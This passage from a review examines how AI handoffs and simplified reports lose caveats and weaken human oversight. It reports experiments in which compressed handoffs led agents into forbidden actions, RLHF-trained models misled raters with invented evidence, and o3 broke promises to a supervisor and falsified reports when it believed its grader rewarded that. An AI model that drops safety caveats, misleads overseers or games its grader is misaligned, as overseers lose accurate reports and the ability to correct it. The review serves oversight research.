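| Passed on the full requirement | 0% | 0% |
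| Introduced a similar past case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Put a plan or deadline ahead of the requirement | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferred responsibility for the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed the record over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Multi-step compression weakened the most requirements, but deferring responsibility led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A likely reason is that an agent told that somebody will handle the approval later has an excuse to proceed, whereas a garbled record doesn't particularly encourage it to. Compression most often lost the responsible party (89 per cent of cases) and the stop status (86 per cent). It lost the fallback in 54 per cent of cases.

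In a separate comparison, with 48 runs for each procedure, light summaries weakened 25 per cent of requirements but led to no forbidden actions. A normal handoff, with two rounds of summarising, weakened all of them, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 54.2 per cent of runs. The procedures also differed in format and framing, so shortening the text may not be the only cause.

These percentages are not estimates for working systems. The tasks were synthetic, with a fixed list of possible actions. In the multi-step conditions, one model simulated all the steps in a single response, instead of separate agents passing text along. The instructions told the acting agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop only for an explicit requirement, not for a caveat. Those instructions made a forbidden action much more likely once a handoff had turned a requirement into a caveat.

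Sun and colleagues gave the acting agent the same damaged handoffs with different instructions. When they told it to check for visible authorisation, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent. Restoring the lost fields eliminated the forbidden actions. After an authorisation check, however, 95.3 per cent of the handoffs were still damaged. A company that looked only at whether its agents had behaved safely would have missed the damage, and an overseer who later read the same notes would still get a misleading account.

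Models varied here as well. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened 65 to 70 per cent of requirements, depending on whether it reasoned first. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 23 per cent and chose no forbidden actions. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 weakened 3 per cent without reasoning and 18 per cent with it, so reasoning did not reliably protect the requirement. An automatic checker produced these scores. Five other models judged a sample of 240 handoffs without seeing the checker's verdicts, and their majority verdict matched the checker's in 93 per cent of the clear cases.

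In human organisations too, a warning can stay in a document but become easy to miss. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers briefed managers on whether foam that had struck the wing could have caused dangerous damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later criticised one of their slides. Its title suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution, but its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The slide also used "significant" without making clear how large or dangerous anything was. The board thought that a senior manager could have read it without realising that lives were at risk, and objected to NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, concluded that "serious analysis requires serious tools". The shuttle broke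 up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The slide was only part of the failure, since the board also found that safety staff had stayed silent and that NASA had grown used to foam strikes over many flights.

### Copying facts along a chain

Information may pass through many agents before it reaches a person. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured what happens when agents in a chain only have to pass on what they receive. Each chain started with a brief containing 12 facts, including deadlines, dependencies and prohibitions, and each agent saw only the previous agent's message. Zeng tried five message formats, from free prose to structured data.

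After six handoffs, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a strong model, still conveyed at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, conveyed between 61 and 82 per cent. The models differed in more than size, but given this contrast, information probably doesn't have to decay whenever agents pass it along.

Accurate copying also preserves errors. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name remained at the end of 83 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the format. If an early agent tells the next one that an administrator has approved the database change when nobody has, later agents will probably repeat it, and an overseer may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

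Zeng asked for a complete handoff each time, which is much easier than deciding what the next reader needs. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages, and suggests that accuracy fell because the stages changed the content instead of only restating it. Sun and colleagues' results support this explanation. In their follow-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash weakened 56 to 60 per cent of requirements, although Zeng found it could copy nearly everything. The tasks were different, but a model's ability to repeat a fact is evidently a poor guide to whether it will preserve the fact's importance when it rewrites a record for someone else.

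### Knowledge that no single agent has

An agent can also fail to pass something on because it has not yet worked it out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text-based games whose rules the player had to discover. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. That was enough space in principle, because each game's designer had stated all its rules within the same limit.

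By the end, the chain of eight agents typically performed about as well as the single agent had after four rounds. Liu scored each round from 0 to 5 and calculated the loss as a share of what the single agent had learned:

share lost = (score with full memory − score with notes) / (score with full memory − score with no information)

| Model | Score with full memory | Score with notes | Share lost |
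|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.57 | 4.12 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 3.77 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.07 | 2.40 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.52 | 1.94 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.22 | 1.79 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.13 | 1.87 | 30% |

The two strongest models lost the smallest shares, but among the rest, weaker models did not always lose more. GPT-6 Luna learned the least but lost a smaller share than the three models above it. Stronger models also lost information on different games from weaker ones. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing on games it could solve within two rounds with full memory, but about one point out of five on games that took it more than four rounds or that it never solved. If this carries over to real work, a better model would report routine jobs more completely but still lose information on the hardest ones, where an overseer most needs help.

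Most of the loss for the two strongest models came from writing each note based on the previous one. When Liu let the writer consult the full record of earlier rounds but kept the 300-character limit, GPT-6 Astra recovered 82 per cent of the loss and GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70 per cent on the ten games where each model had lost the most. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40 per cent, so a weaker model may need help summarising even when it has all the evidence. A new agent that received the complete record did about as well as one that had played every round, so replacing one agent with another did not itself cause a clear loss.

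The record matters because agents usually kept the rules they were given but rarely worked out missing ones. For the two strongest models, a rule stated correctly in one note was also stated correctly in the next almost 90 per cent of the time, while a missing rule appeared in the next note only about 15 per cent of the time. Agents had difficulty working out missing rules because each saw only one round and had little to compare it with.

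Something similar could happen if three agents worked on the database in turn and each saw one backup fail after a change to the structure of the tables. Each might dismiss the failure as a fluke and leave it out of a short note. Nobody would then notice that backups fail after every such change, and the overseer's report would not mention the failures, even though no agent had tried to hide them. Liu's games are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of the same size occur in software engineering.

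### What a confidence score leaves out

An agent can shorten its message further by sending only its conclusion and how confident it is. *LProp* (2026) proposes a way to carry uncertainty through an agent's work, motivated by the concern that later steps may treat a tentative judgement as settled if the handoff omits its uncertainty. A confidence score alone does not solve this, because the next agent still can't see which other possibilities remain.

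*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that even a perfectly accurate score can omit the information needed to answer a question. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that the delivery matches the order. The two reports together give no indication of whether it does, although the agents could settle the question by each naming the type it knows.

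Chu and Shen define the loss as the uncertainty that remains after the agents share their probabilities, minus the uncertainty that would remain if they shared all their evidence:

loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Here Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents know, P is the set of probabilities they report and U is their private evidence. H, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain the outcome still is. In the connector example, the probabilities leave one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss, while the evidence leaves none.

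In a larger version of the task, with capacity and temperature limits as well as connectors, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Forwarding the underlying facts to a model gave the right answer in all 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where each agent had an independent sensor reading about the same machine. A confidence score is therefore most likely to mislead when the answer depends on how separate facts combine. For example, one agent may know that nobody has tested the rollback, and another that last night's backup failed. Each could honestly report that the change will probably succeed, but an overseer who knew both facts would refuse it because neither way of recovering the data is reliable.

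The agent with the evidence also has to know what the reader needs. In another task, one agent held a table of service decisions and another knew which entry mattered. Under a tight limit on message length, the agents got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the first sent entries without knowing the question, and in all 100 when the question came first. More compact messages removed this advantage for small tables. A full table of 1,024 entries fitted into a longer message, but the model reading it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until the researchers allowed it more reasoning. An overseer with a few minutes to approve a change would probably find a complete record even harder to use, so asking about the rollback before the agent writes its report may help more than receiving everything afterwards.

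## When does a simpler explanation help an overseer, and when does it harm?

A simplified report is easier to follow than a full one but may leave out a danger. Whether it helps an overseer on balance depends on how much of the full report they would have understood and on what the simplified version keeps.

### What a summary can add in theory

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is more useful than another for making decisions. Suppose an agent writes a full report on a database change, and someone who has seen only that report writes a plain version. Blackwell's result implies that an overseer who can use the full report will, on average, decide at least as well with it as with the plain version. This holds no matter what the overseer stands to gain or lose, or how likely a fault seemed beforehand.

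In symbols, let θ be the true state of the change (sound or faulty), s the full report and t the plain version. The plain version is a "garbling" of the full report if

P(t | θ) = Σₛ P(t | s) P(s | θ)

The term P(t | s) is the chance that the writer turns report s into version t. It doesn't depend on θ, because the writer knows about the change only through the report. An overseer with the full report could write the plain version themselves and then make the decision they would have made on receiving it. They can therefore do at least as well with the full report as with the plain version.

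This argument assumes that the overseer understands everything in the full report and has time to read it, so it doesn't apply to a weaker overseer. *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), uses the term "inferential capability gap" for the difference between what a system can work out and what its user can follow. Their method simplifies the system's model of its task, one transformation at a time, to produce an explanation suited to the user. Blackwell's result also doesn't apply if the writer adds something that the full report lacks, such as a definition of "rollback" or the outcome of a further test.

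### The database change in numbers

Suppose that approving a sound change gains 10, approving a faulty one costs 100, and declining gives 0. If 5 per cent of changes are faulty, an overseer with no report should approve all of them, for an average value of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose the full report contains a caveat, such as that nobody has tested the rollback, in 80 per cent of faulty cases and 10 per cent of sound ones. When there is a caveat, the chance of a fault rises from 5 to about 30 per cent. At these stakes it is worth declining whenever that chance exceeds 1 in 11, so the overseer should decline every change with a caveat and approve the rest:

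0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 7.55

The caveat is therefore worth 3.05 per change to an overseer who understands it. Suppose 40 per cent of overseers understand the full report, 90 per cent understand the plain one, and anyone who doesn't understand the report they get approves the change anyway. Let r be the share of caveats that the plain version keeps (the retention rate), and assume for now that r is the same for sound and faulty changes.

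- Value of the full report: 4.5 + 0.4 × 3.05 = 5.72
- Value of the plain report: 4.5 + 0.9 × r × 3.05

The plain report is better if r, the share of caveats it keeps, is above 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent. It can lose half the caveats and still be better, because many more people understand the ones that remain.

The plain report has to keep more of the caveats when the stakes are higher. If a faulty change cost 300, an overseer with no report should decline every change, and so should one who doesn't understand the report. The plain report would then have to keep about 72 per cent of the caveats to beat the full one. If it kept less than half, it would be worse than no report, because it would lead overseers to approve changes they would otherwise have declined.

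It also matters which caveats disappear. Return to the original stakes and suppose that the plain version loses every caveat about a faulty change and none about a sound one. An overseer who understands the report and follows it gets

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55

This is less than the 4.5 from approving everything unread, because the overseer rejects some sound changes and approves all the faulty ones. Yet this version keeps 70 per cent of all caveats, because sound changes are so much more common, and it would easily pass a test that required 44 per cent. A report can therefore have a high average retention rate and still be harmful.

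Blackwell's result still holds here, since an overseer who knew how the report had lost its caveats would ignore the remaining ones and get 4.5 again. The harm comes from treating the report as a fair selection when it isn't. The selection could be unfair because of concealment, or because the most serious doubts are the hardest to explain briefly.

All these figures are invented. Experiments can help show whether plain texts are easier to understand, whether people act on the caveats in them, and whether easy reading itself makes people more willing to approve.

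### Easier reading and more confidence

In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read summaries of research papers at three levels of difficulty, the hardest made up of sentences from the paper itself. Newcomers to a topic gained most from the simplest summaries. In the first experiment, people who had never heard of the topic rated the simplest summaries 1.49 points easier to read on a five-point scale than the original text, and were 1.16 points more confident that they understood.

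The simplest summaries in the first two experiments left out more than half of the original text's content. For the third experiment, the researchers told a model to explain every detail instead of removing any.

| Simplest version | Information kept | Average length | Gain in reading ease for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 48% | 359 words | 1.49 points |
| GPT-3, free to omit | 42% | 259 words | 1.64 points |
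| GPT-3.5, told to explain every detail | 98% | 1,005 words | 0.36 points |

The original text averaged 483 words. Keeping nearly everything doubled the length and removed most of the gain in reading ease. In the database example, a higher retention rate may mean that a smaller share of readers understand. But the researchers counted all kinds of information together, so the table doesn't show how many caveats were kept.

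Readers who knew something about a topic rated the three versions about equally, but they read less of the simple ones. Each summary had five sections, which readers had to click to open. The most knowledgeable readers skipped 0.68 more sections of the simplest version than of the original text in the first experiment, and 0.90 more in the second. Readers skipped the section on limitations most often.

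This is a warning for experts who supervise AI systems from plain reports, but the evidence is limited. Limitations made up 25 per cent of all skipped sections, compared with 20 per cent if skips had been spread evenly across the five sections. Only 26 of the 597 topic ratings in the first experiment were at the highest level that anyone chose. Nobody in these experiments had to make a decision, and the researchers measured how well people thought they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

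Readers who feel they understand an explanation can become too confident in their own judgement. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, review experiments on what they call the easiness effect. In one experiment, people read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. The easy version made readers agree more with the claim, trust their own judgement more and feel less need to consult an expert. The claims were equally complex in both versions, so readers of the easy version were no better qualified to judge them.

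The effect also occurs with published articles. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes a study in which 73 German adults read real health articles, some from the popular press and some from outlets for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were less likely to say they needed an expert's advice.

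Scharrer and colleagues then tested whether prior beliefs change the effect, using 43 students who were convinced that people cause climate change. Easy texts affected the students' judgements only when the claim fitted that belief, perhaps because a claim that conflicted with it reminded them how little they knew. If the same is true of overseers, one who expects a database change to work would be more vulnerable to an easy-to-read report than one who already suspects a problem.

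These ratings all measure belief and intention, and it is less clear what people do afterwards. In the third experiment by August and colleagues, newcomers requested the original paper 11 percentage points more often after the simplest summary than after the hardest. Easy reading may have made them curious. In the first experiment, people who knew slightly more about the topic requested it 18 points less often. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people animated summaries of studies. Viewers found the plain summaries more credible and felt more confident that they could evaluate the research, but they were no more or less inclined to look further into it. It is too early to conclude that plain reports stop overseers from checking.

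### Jargon can hide an empty explanation

Plain language may make claims more persuasive, but whether technical language is safer depends on how good the explanation is, according to *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025). The paper compared explanations with and without technical terms in nine experiments with 6,698 people.

Some of the explanations were circular. One explained why certain sweets give off sparks when crushed by stating that crushing them "can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and release the light as electromagnetic waves. Readers found the circular explanations more satisfying with jargon like this, but no easier to understand.

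| Explanation | Jargon | Change in satisfaction | Change in ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | No clear change |
| Circular | In place of plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Complete | Added | No clear change | −0.55 |
| Complete | In place of plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Laypeople noticed the gap in a circular explanation when it had no jargon, but when jargon was added, they assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled the gap. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms.

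The bottom row agrees with the easiness effect, since replacing plain words with jargon made a sound explanation less satisfying. Jargon made an explanation more satisfying only when it explained little. For example, an agent might write that a rollback is safe "because snapshot isolation preserves transactional state". In plain words, this could be "the rollback is safe because it keeps the data safe", and even a novice can see that this gives no reason. Simplifying would help the overseer here because the technical wording hid the lack of a reason.

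The illusion weakened when readers tried to answer a follow-up question about a circular explanation or to write their own explanation. They became less satisfied with the jargon-filled version and saw more gaps in it. An overseer who tries to say in their own words why the rollback is safe might also notice gaps in the explanation they were given. However, the experiments measured satisfaction, and participants didn't have to approve or reject anything.

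### Explanations and actual decisions

Several studies have tested whether AI explanations change people's decisions. Most compare an explanation with none, or one format with another, rather than a plain report with a full one. They show how persuasive a fluent explanation can be, but provide only indirect evidence about the effects of simplifying. The press-release study by Yavchitz and colleagues is closer to a direct test, because assessors judged the same treatments more favourably after reading the press release than after reading the paper.

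In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI system classified 10 of them correctly. Everyone saw the system's prediction. Depending on their group, some saw only its confidence score alongside it, while others saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a model that can read images.

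| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation helped people most when the AI was right and harmed their performance most when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people who saw the explanation also gained the most overall, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only a confidence score. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the formats, but the extra harm from wrong advice was significant.

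Average accuracy treats all mistakes as equally serious. Weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong, the explanation's extra benefit over the confidence score was about 4 points and its extra damage about 1 point. The explanation would do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than about four times as serious as missing right advice, as in the database example, where a bad approval is ten times as serious as a missed good one.

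The explanations seldom described signs that were absent from the image. More often they cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, such as an irregular border, and laypeople couldn't tell how weak this evidence was. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. So an explanation can mislead a less expert overseer by leaving out how poorly a case fits the criteria. A more careful explanation might do less harm, since the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone and GPT-4V is now an old model.

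In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions, and wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. This is weak evidence of resilience, because their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases without help, so a wrong suggestion had few correct answers to displace. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because the students did the same task and more of them deferred to the AI completely. In Columbia University's account of the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that an expert can check an explanation against what they know. A novice has less to check it against and may be persuaded by the explanation alone.

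When doctors saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation before forming their own view, the share who were wrong every time the AI was wrong also rose by 19 percentage points. With only about 19 doctors in each group, that is three or four people. According to Bowman and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Bansal and others also found that teams did worse when the AI presented its answer before the person had tried the problem, and that simple explanations made people trust the AI too much.

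### When explanations cancel the benefit of advice

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 submissions to a health competition, making 3,002 decisions in all. Some evaluators worked without AI. Others received an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, with or without a written rationale. The recommendations came from GPT-4, according to a seminar notice from UMass.

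Evaluators who received recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than those who worked alone. The 2025 conference paper reports that both groups with AI help outperformed the group without it. Evaluators who saw a rationale followed the recommendations more often than those who saw none, but their decisions were no better.

A later version of the research, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not. Both versions found that explanations added nothing useful, but they differ on whether explanations also cancelled the benefit of the recommendations.

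The later version attributes the problem to fewer "productive overrides", cases where a person correctly overrules the AI. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection, and evaluators turned down more proposals that an expert panel thought worth pursuing. For a database overseer, this would mean refusing sound changes, which is a less serious mistake than approving unsound ones. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, notes that explanations also reduced the number of weak proposals that got through. Given the stakes in the database example, that trade-off might even be worthwhile.

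The study is therefore good evidence that people can rely on a written rationale instead of checking for themselves, but it doesn't show that rationales make people approve dangerous things. It measured quality by agreement with four experts, since nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed.

Some explanations do improve decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about the fairness of an AI's parole advice and found that they made people's decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the advice and the explanations to control how biased the advice was, and they caution that the results may not generalise to real systems. One possible reason for the different outcome is that these explanations gave people grounds to question a recommendation, whereas the rationales for proposals and skin images supported it.

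### Do readers act on caveats and stated doubt?

Keeping a caveat helps only if the overseer takes it into account. Bott and colleagues found in 2019 that caveats in science news conveyed caution to readers without making the stories less interesting. The study measured how readers rated the stories, but not what they did as a result.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, and some of them also received answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some of the wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Rewording a hedge could therefore reduce its effect even if a checker still counts the hedge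 as present.

A confidence score by itself did not prevent laypeople's accuracy in the dermatology study from falling by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. But no group in that experiment saw a prediction without a score, so the score may have prevented an even larger fall.

Warning readers about a text has had mixed results. Scharrer and colleagues report that telling readers a topic is complex or controversial weakens the easiness effect but doesn't remove it. Salzmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which texts carried labels warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The labels made readers more sceptical and keener to consult an expert, but easy texts still persuaded them more than difficult ones. In their own experiment, showing people a video meant to counter the easiness effect before they saw the summaries made no difference.

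These results suggest that a warning about a specific claim works better than general advice to be careful. For the database change, writing "nobody has tested the rollback" is probably more useful than ending every report with a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

### When a model reads the summary

The weaker overseer may be another model. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a language model judge whether 74 long Japanese medical videos were genuine or false. The model received either the full transcript or one of three shorter versions: sentences about health extracted verbatim by another model, a set of retrieved passages, or an ordinary summary.

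| What the judge read | False videos accepted as genuine (of 64) | Genuine videos rejected as false (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Extracted sentences | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |

The judge accepted half of the false videos when it read the summaries. All the transcripts fitted within the length it could process, so this is close to the case in Blackwell's result, where the reader can use the full report and shortening it can only lose information.

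With full transcripts, the judge also labelled 69 of the 74 videos false, so some of its success came from rejecting nearly everything. With summaries, it accepted more of both the genuine and the false videos. Even so, its score on a standard measure that accounts for the uneven numbers of genuine and false videos fell from 0.52 with full transcripts to 0.21 with summaries, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

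The summaries removed conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I wonder", along with emotional and personal language, in effect removing signs that the speaker was unreliable. They also had a larger share of technical and institutional terms. Wake and colleagues suggest that these changes made false videos seem more coherent and authoritative. Certainty inflation doesn't explain the result, because the summaries contained fewer words expressing certainty as well as fewer expressing doubt.

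The extracted sentences support this explanation. In a sample of eight videos, the extracts included only 23 per cent of the sentences about health, yet the judge accepted far fewer false videos when given extracts than when given summaries. Keeping the speaker's own words may have mattered more than covering everything, though the methods also differed in other ways. The study used small, older models, and one researcher labelled the videos, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

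For a model that oversees an agent, the equivalent signs might be a command the agent tried five times or a test it abandoned halfway. A summary could omit these signs even if it kept every caveat the agent wrote, because they aren't caveats. If the overseeing model can process the full log, giving it a summary instead may save money but remove evidence it needs to recognize unreliable work.

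## Why might training reward a model for leaving things out?

A language model can drop a caveat without being told to. Developers first train it to predict text, mostly written by people, and then adjust it with rewards for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Either stage could teach the model to leave things out, and three explanations are plausible.

| Possible cause | What studies have shown | What is still conjecture |
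|---|---|---|
| Habits copied from human writing | Press releases and lay summaries often lack limits and harms. | Models omit caveats because they learned from such texts. |
| A learned guess about what the reader wants | Models give slightly thinner answers to plainly worded questions. | The model is guessing about the reader, and training taught it to. |
| Reward from raters who prefer clear, confident answers | Training can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. | This pressure removes caveats from explanations. |

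Copying human writers is probably not the whole explanation. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested broadened medical findings more often than expert summarisers did, and the models Belem and colleagues tested changed certainty more often than journalists did. The models may still have picked up the habits of weaker writers. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same texts before and after its reward training. If it dropped as many caveats before the training as after, reward would not be needed to explain the loss.

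ChatGPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B both gave clarity as a reason for leaving things out, which seems to reflect a guess about the reader. Training could also shape that guess. If raters reward short answers to plain questions, the model would learn to guess that people who ask plain questions want short answers.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

The reward explanation is the easiest to follow step by step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it would work like this:

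1. A rater sees two reports on the same database change. One describes it as working and ready. The other adds that nobody has tested the rollback.
2. The rater is not a database engineer and cannot check either report.
3. The rater prefers the one without doubts.
4. A reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, gives higher scores to reports without doubts.
5. Training adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, so such reports become more common.

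The rater doesn't need to have bad values for this to happen. Lang and Forré separate what an AI system did from what the evaluator believes it did:

- true value = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)
- feedback = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

Here ω is a feature of the system's behaviour, R(ω) is how much the evaluator values it, λ(ω) is the degree to which it is present, and ε(ω) is the degree to which the evaluator believes it is present. Suppose the evaluator values a working change at 10 and an untested rollback at −8. A full report of a change with both features scores 2, which is what the change is worth. A plain report that leaves out the untested rollback scores 10, because the evaluator doesn't know about it.

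Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Reward models commonly assume that if raters choose answer A over answer B with probability p, the difference in reward is ln(p / (1 − p)). RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength β. In the ideal case, training changes the odds of A over B as follows:

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

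If raters choose the report without the caveat 60 per cent of the time and β is 0.1, the odds of the model omitting the caveat rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to include the caveat half the time would then include it less than 2 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and real training may stop well short of the optimum, but even a mild dislike of doubt among raters can clearly matter.

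### Do raters dislike doubt?

The argument depends on the third step, for which the evidence is mixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Hosking and others as evidence that people approve flawed answers when those answers are assertive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs that inspire confidence, even when such outputs make users less sceptical.

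However, most people in the survey by Peters and colleagues preferred "this study suggests" to a flat claim that a treatment works. They were considering how best to report a finding, and people may choose more carefully then than when picking the better of two answers. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are verbose, and a preference for long answers could protect caveats. People who like an assertive tone don't necessarily dislike warnings either, since "nobody has tested the rollback" is as assertive as "the change is ready".

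Raters' preferences may also change as they tire. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve an agent's work quickly and developers treat those approvals as signs of success. Training could then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This is a conjecture, and they do not present an experiment that shows it happening.

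### An early experiment and its critics

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried both a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and one specific to the task. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had used in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

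| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on either task. The story model learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence or selective quotations from the text. Selective quotation is the tactic closest to dropping a caveat, although the researchers did not count caveats. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Rewarding approval can therefore favour complex output as well as simple output, if the complexity hides faults better.

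Later work casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories. The model being trained saw such short extracts that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer. It could not learn to answer correctly, so it could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

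Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally. The cuts were therefore not the only reason the results differed from the original ones. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two set-ups.

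In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers explain that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time cannot check long documents either. This is a fair reason to keep the rater uninformed, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model, since an agent usually knows more about its own work than its overseer does. Neither the model nor the reward model had the full story in the original experiment, and both had it in the corrected one, so neither experiment shows how a well-informed model behaves when its rater cannot check its work.

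The programming task comes closer to that situation, because the model could read most of the problems in full while the reward depended on a weak check. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Even so, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs. They also agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and report that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

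### Learning what the grader wants

More recent evidence comes from much stronger models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed its grader would reward. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

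To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

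| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar change. On neutral choices of coding style, the late version also followed the grader more than the early one on average, but the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks. Training that rewards cheating on tests also raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style, from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

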